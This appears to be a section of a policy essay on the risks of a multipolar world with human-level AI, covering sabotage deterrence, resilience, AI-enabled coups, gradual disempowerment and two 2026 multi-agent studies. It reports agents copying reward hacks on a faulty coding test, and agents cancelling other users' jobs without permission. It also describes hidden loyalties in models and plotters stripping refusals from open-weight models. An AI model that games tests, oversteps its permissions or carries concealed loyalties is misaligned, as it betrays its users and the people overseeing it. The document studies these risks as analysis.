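A threat to stop a project works only if rivals notice the project in time, are able to stop it, and are willing to accept the consequences. The project also has to look different from ordinary AI work, or nobody will know what is forbidden.

MAIM passes these tests best when one country has a few huge training sites and everyone agrees that it is about to pull ahead. Even then, sabotage would mostly cause delay. Wrecking a three-month training run in its last week would set the developer back about three months, or less if it had saved copies of the model along the way.

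If AI is only human-level and many parties have it, sabotage can't take it away from them. Owners would keep copies of their models in many places, and anyone could download the open-weight ones. An attack on data centres could reduce the number of AI workers a rival has, but those workers would also be running hospitals, banks and power grids, so the victim would see it as an attack on its economy and would probably retaliate in kind. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore a poor way to undo a multipolar world of human-level AI or to settle disputes within one.

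The threat of attack might still discourage a power from trying to go beyond human level. More rivals would strengthen the threat but also make mistaken attacks more likely. If each of five rivals had a 40% chance of discovering and stopping a secret project, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. If each also had a 2% chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, there would be a mistaken attack in about one year out of ten. These figures assume that the rivals act independently, but in practice some might leave the risky work to others. Mistakes would be hard to avoid because advanced research and everyday use run on the same chips.

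Root's result is another reason to be wary of relying on mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors value it because it should produce restraint, but in Root's simplest game, both sides sabotage each other when they fail to cooperate, and both end up worse off.

### Restraint and resilience

Two other proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on what the United States could do alone.

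The Rideout strategy borrows from the Cold War, when each superpower made its nuclear forces hard to destroy and so had less reason to fire first. The strategy's goals are for the American AI industry to be able to survive attacks and for the armed forces to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. It aims to avoid a disaster on the way to advanced AI and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

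Rideout suits a plateau well because a country that can absorb the first blow has little reason to strike early if better AI can't give its rival a decisive lead. Many of the preparations, such as spare transformers, backup data centres and faster software repairs, would be useful whether or not the plateau lasted, and a middle power could afford some of them.

Rideout also conflicts with MAIM. Sabotage deters a country only if its data centres are vulnerable, and Rideout would make them less vulnerable. A rival might see the hardening as preparation for a race. Washington could reduce that suspicion by first protecting the systems that serve the public and leaving its largest research sites easier to inspect. Rideout would do little about a rival that reaches superintelligence, since backup equipment is unlikely to help for long against an opponent that can invent weapons faster than anyone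 can counter them.

### Seizing power inside one state

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow told an elite unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers declined, and the coup collapsed within three days.

People can refuse to help a leader seize power. Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI could remove this protection, even if the AI were only about as able as the people it replaced. A leader who has to persuade 10,000 human officers faces the risk that each might refuse on grounds of conscience. If those officers are copies of one model, the leader has to get only one set of instructions past one set of safeguards. A hidden loyalty in the model would be worse still, because every copy would share it. The plotters could be in the government, the armed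 forces or the company that supplies the model.

An AI company might refuse to help plotters, as Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But if AI capabilities had plateaued, its refusal would matter less, because other models would be just as good. The plotters could take an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing.

After a successful coup in one country, other powers could still resist the new ruler, so the balance among states wouldn't end immediately. But a ruler who no longer needed the public's cooperation could spend more of the country's income on chips and weapons, and could start a war without worrying about how voters would react to their children's deaths. Rival governments might also be tempted to intervene while the plotters were still weak.

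One warning sign would be a single company's model coming to run the army, the police and the courts' records. Others would be a government removing a model's ability to refuse unlawful orders, letting a single official change its instructions, or stopping outsiders from inspecting the logs. Laying off human officers is a more important sign than buying AI, because officers can still stop an army that needs them, even if it has AI.

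Governments have good defences if they use them early. They can buy from several suppliers, require several people in different institutions to approve changes, and train military AI to obey the law over any individual. A plateau in AI capabilities makes this easier, since switching suppliers means losing little capability and the rules don't go out of date every few months. But some of the people who would have to adopt these defences are those who would gain most from leaving them out.

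### Losing control gradually

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software to assist managers, and it gradually replaces people in jobs up to and including the chief executive's. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, in what he calls a "production web", and outgrow those that keep people in charge. Boards see rising profits but can no longer tell whether the companies serve anyone's interests. Eventually the companies use up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

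Competition could break down the balance even if no AI plots against people. A company that slowed down would lose its customers to one that didn't, so fixing any single AI or company would change little. States could face the same pressure. A government that kept human officials in every decision might fear that a rival's automated ministries would outperform them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning. It argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work better, the need disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could come to resemble one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. The economy, the state and culture would also affect one another. For example, richer AI companies could buy more political influence and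 use it to weaken the laws that protect human workers.

This failure requires only human-level AI, and a plateau gives it time to happen. It is probably the most natural way for a peaceful multipolar world to go wrong. It could also go unnoticed, because the same states and companies would still exist.

Several indicators could give early warning. One is the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages. Another is how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether the service could still function if they did so more often. A third is how much automated firms sell to households compared with how much they sell to each other.

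An obvious objection is that the AI's human owners could tell it to stop. Shareholders don't want to run out of drinking water, and a competent AI adviser would warn them. Voters could tax the companies and share out the money, and the AI could help them understand what was happening. This objection is strong against Critch's ending, in which nearly everyone loses, including the owners, but weaker against a future in which a few thousand owners do very well and everyone else depends on their goodwill. Owners and voters also have to act while the AI still follows their orders, and competition gives each country a reason to wait for another to act first.

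### Experiments on AI agents with different owners

Two 2026 studies tested how groups of AI agents behave when nobody is fully in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. It used up to five frontier models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a full clinic calendar, and group orders or bookings. The users' requests conflicted mildly but left room for compromise.

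| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |

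In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. When the agents couldn't talk, Opus 5's score on the computing budget fell to 7%. But at the clinic, silent teams of Opus 5 agents did better than talking ones.

As the computing-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, the agent placing the order received the special request in 94–99% of runs, but in only 47–67% was the request in view when the agent committed.

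Simple rules fixed many of these failures. When the researchers reran failed group orders and blocked teams from checking out with unread messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without the block. Clearer booking instructions raised the score of Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's score without those instructions.

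Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models to study whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent had to write code for a problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. It could also submit honest code and fail the test, or report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the results still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%).

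Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents limited the share to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

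Claude Opus 5.5 didn't follow the pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Contagion therefore depends heavily on the model. If most governments ran copies of the same few models, the world could be much safer or much more dangerous than an average of these results suggests.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about states. The agents in *Worse Together* couldn't punish one another or build reputations over years, as governments can. *Worse Together* compared them with a single agent that knew what everyone wanted and tried to serve them all, which is an optimistic model of a world government. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of his experiments.

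The studies are more useful for predicting how AI systems within and between governments might behave. Suppose two navies' AI systems are managing ships in the same strait. If one acts without reading a message it has received, that could be as dangerous as receiving no message. Requiring the system to read the hotline before it fires would add little burden. If one navy's AI breaks a rule of engagement and its commanders accept the result, the navy's other systems might copy the violation faster than the commanders can object. Researchers could test these possibilities with simulated navies, including agents that remember past encounters and can retaliate.

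### Are several powers safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humanity may be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good result. If there were many, about 10% of them would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as part of a coalition, much as small states do.

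How much it helps to have several AIs instead of one depends on how many of them must be friendly. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one of ten is friendly is 65%, but the chance that at least half are is only about 0.2%. Independence is also doubtful, because developers train their models in similar ways and copy one another's methods, so the AIs might all be friendly or all unfriendly together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that long conflicts could make several powers more dangerous than one, with people as the casualties.

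The argument works better for states with human-level AI. A single world government that turned tyrannical might last forever, because nobody outside it could help its subjects or show them that life could be different. With several powers, one can go badly wrong while the others contain it, take in refugees and learn from its mistakes.

Competition between powers could erode safety. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom on precautions and regulation, in which states that don't put power first lose influence to those that do. A single power could stop to fix a problem without worrying that another would overtake it. More powers also mean more chances for a disaster that affects everyone. If each power had a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of one over ten years would be about 10% with one power and 39% with five.

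Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that safety and competition don't have to conflict. Over a long contest, a country's benefit from AI is its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gained 10% of its income from AI each year and lost 6% to accidents would do worse than one that gained 8% and lost 1%. Safety and competition should conflict least at a plateau, when no rival is about to pull far ahead and customers can choose the more reliable of two equally capable systems.

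But Jackson's argument covers only the harm a country itself suffers. If a careless laboratory releases an engineered virus, the damage spreads worldwide, so the laboratory's country saves the full cost of precautions but bears only part of the damage. Competition can reward a safe hospital system or a reliable air-traffic controller without giving any country enough reason to prevent a pandemic. To prevent such dangers, the powers would need common rules and a way to verify compliance, even if they competed over everything else.
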